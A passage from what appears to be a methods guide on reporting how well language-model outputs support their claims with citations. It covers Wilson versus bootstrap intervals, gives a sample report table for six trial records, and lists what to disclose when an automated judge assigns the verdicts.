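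The bootstrap fails if the data contain no unsupported claims, because every resample then gives 0% and the interval has no width. A Wilson interval, which Ozturk and Aydiner use for proportions, still has width in this case. If none of 15 claims is unsupported, its upper limit is about 20%. The Wilson interval assumes independent observations, so the true limit may be higher when several claims come from the same response.

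### A minimal report

A short table can keep format and support apart and still give readers enough to calculate most of the other rates. For the six trial records, it would look like this:

| Part | Item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Schema-valid outputs | 5 of 6 |
| Format | Refusals | 1 of 6 |
| Support | Evidence used | The passage cited for each claim |
| Support | Claims checked | 25, from 5 responses |
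| Support | Verdicts | 17 fully supported, 1 partly supported, 4 not addressed, 0 contradicted |
| Support | Claims without a verdict | 2 with no citation, 1 with a source that does not open |
| Support | Unsupported claims | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Support | Unsupported claims in schema-valid outputs | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Support | Unsupported claims in invalid outputs | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Support | Responses with an unsupported claim | 4 of 5 |
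| Support | Verifier | People, so no correction for judge error |
| Support | 95% interval | None, because five responses are too few |

If a judge gave the verdicts, the report also needs the judge's name and version, the raw and corrected rates, q₀ and q₁ with their intervals, and how many claims people labelled as supported and how many as unsupported. Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether the compared models share a calibration and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim about the result rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable number.
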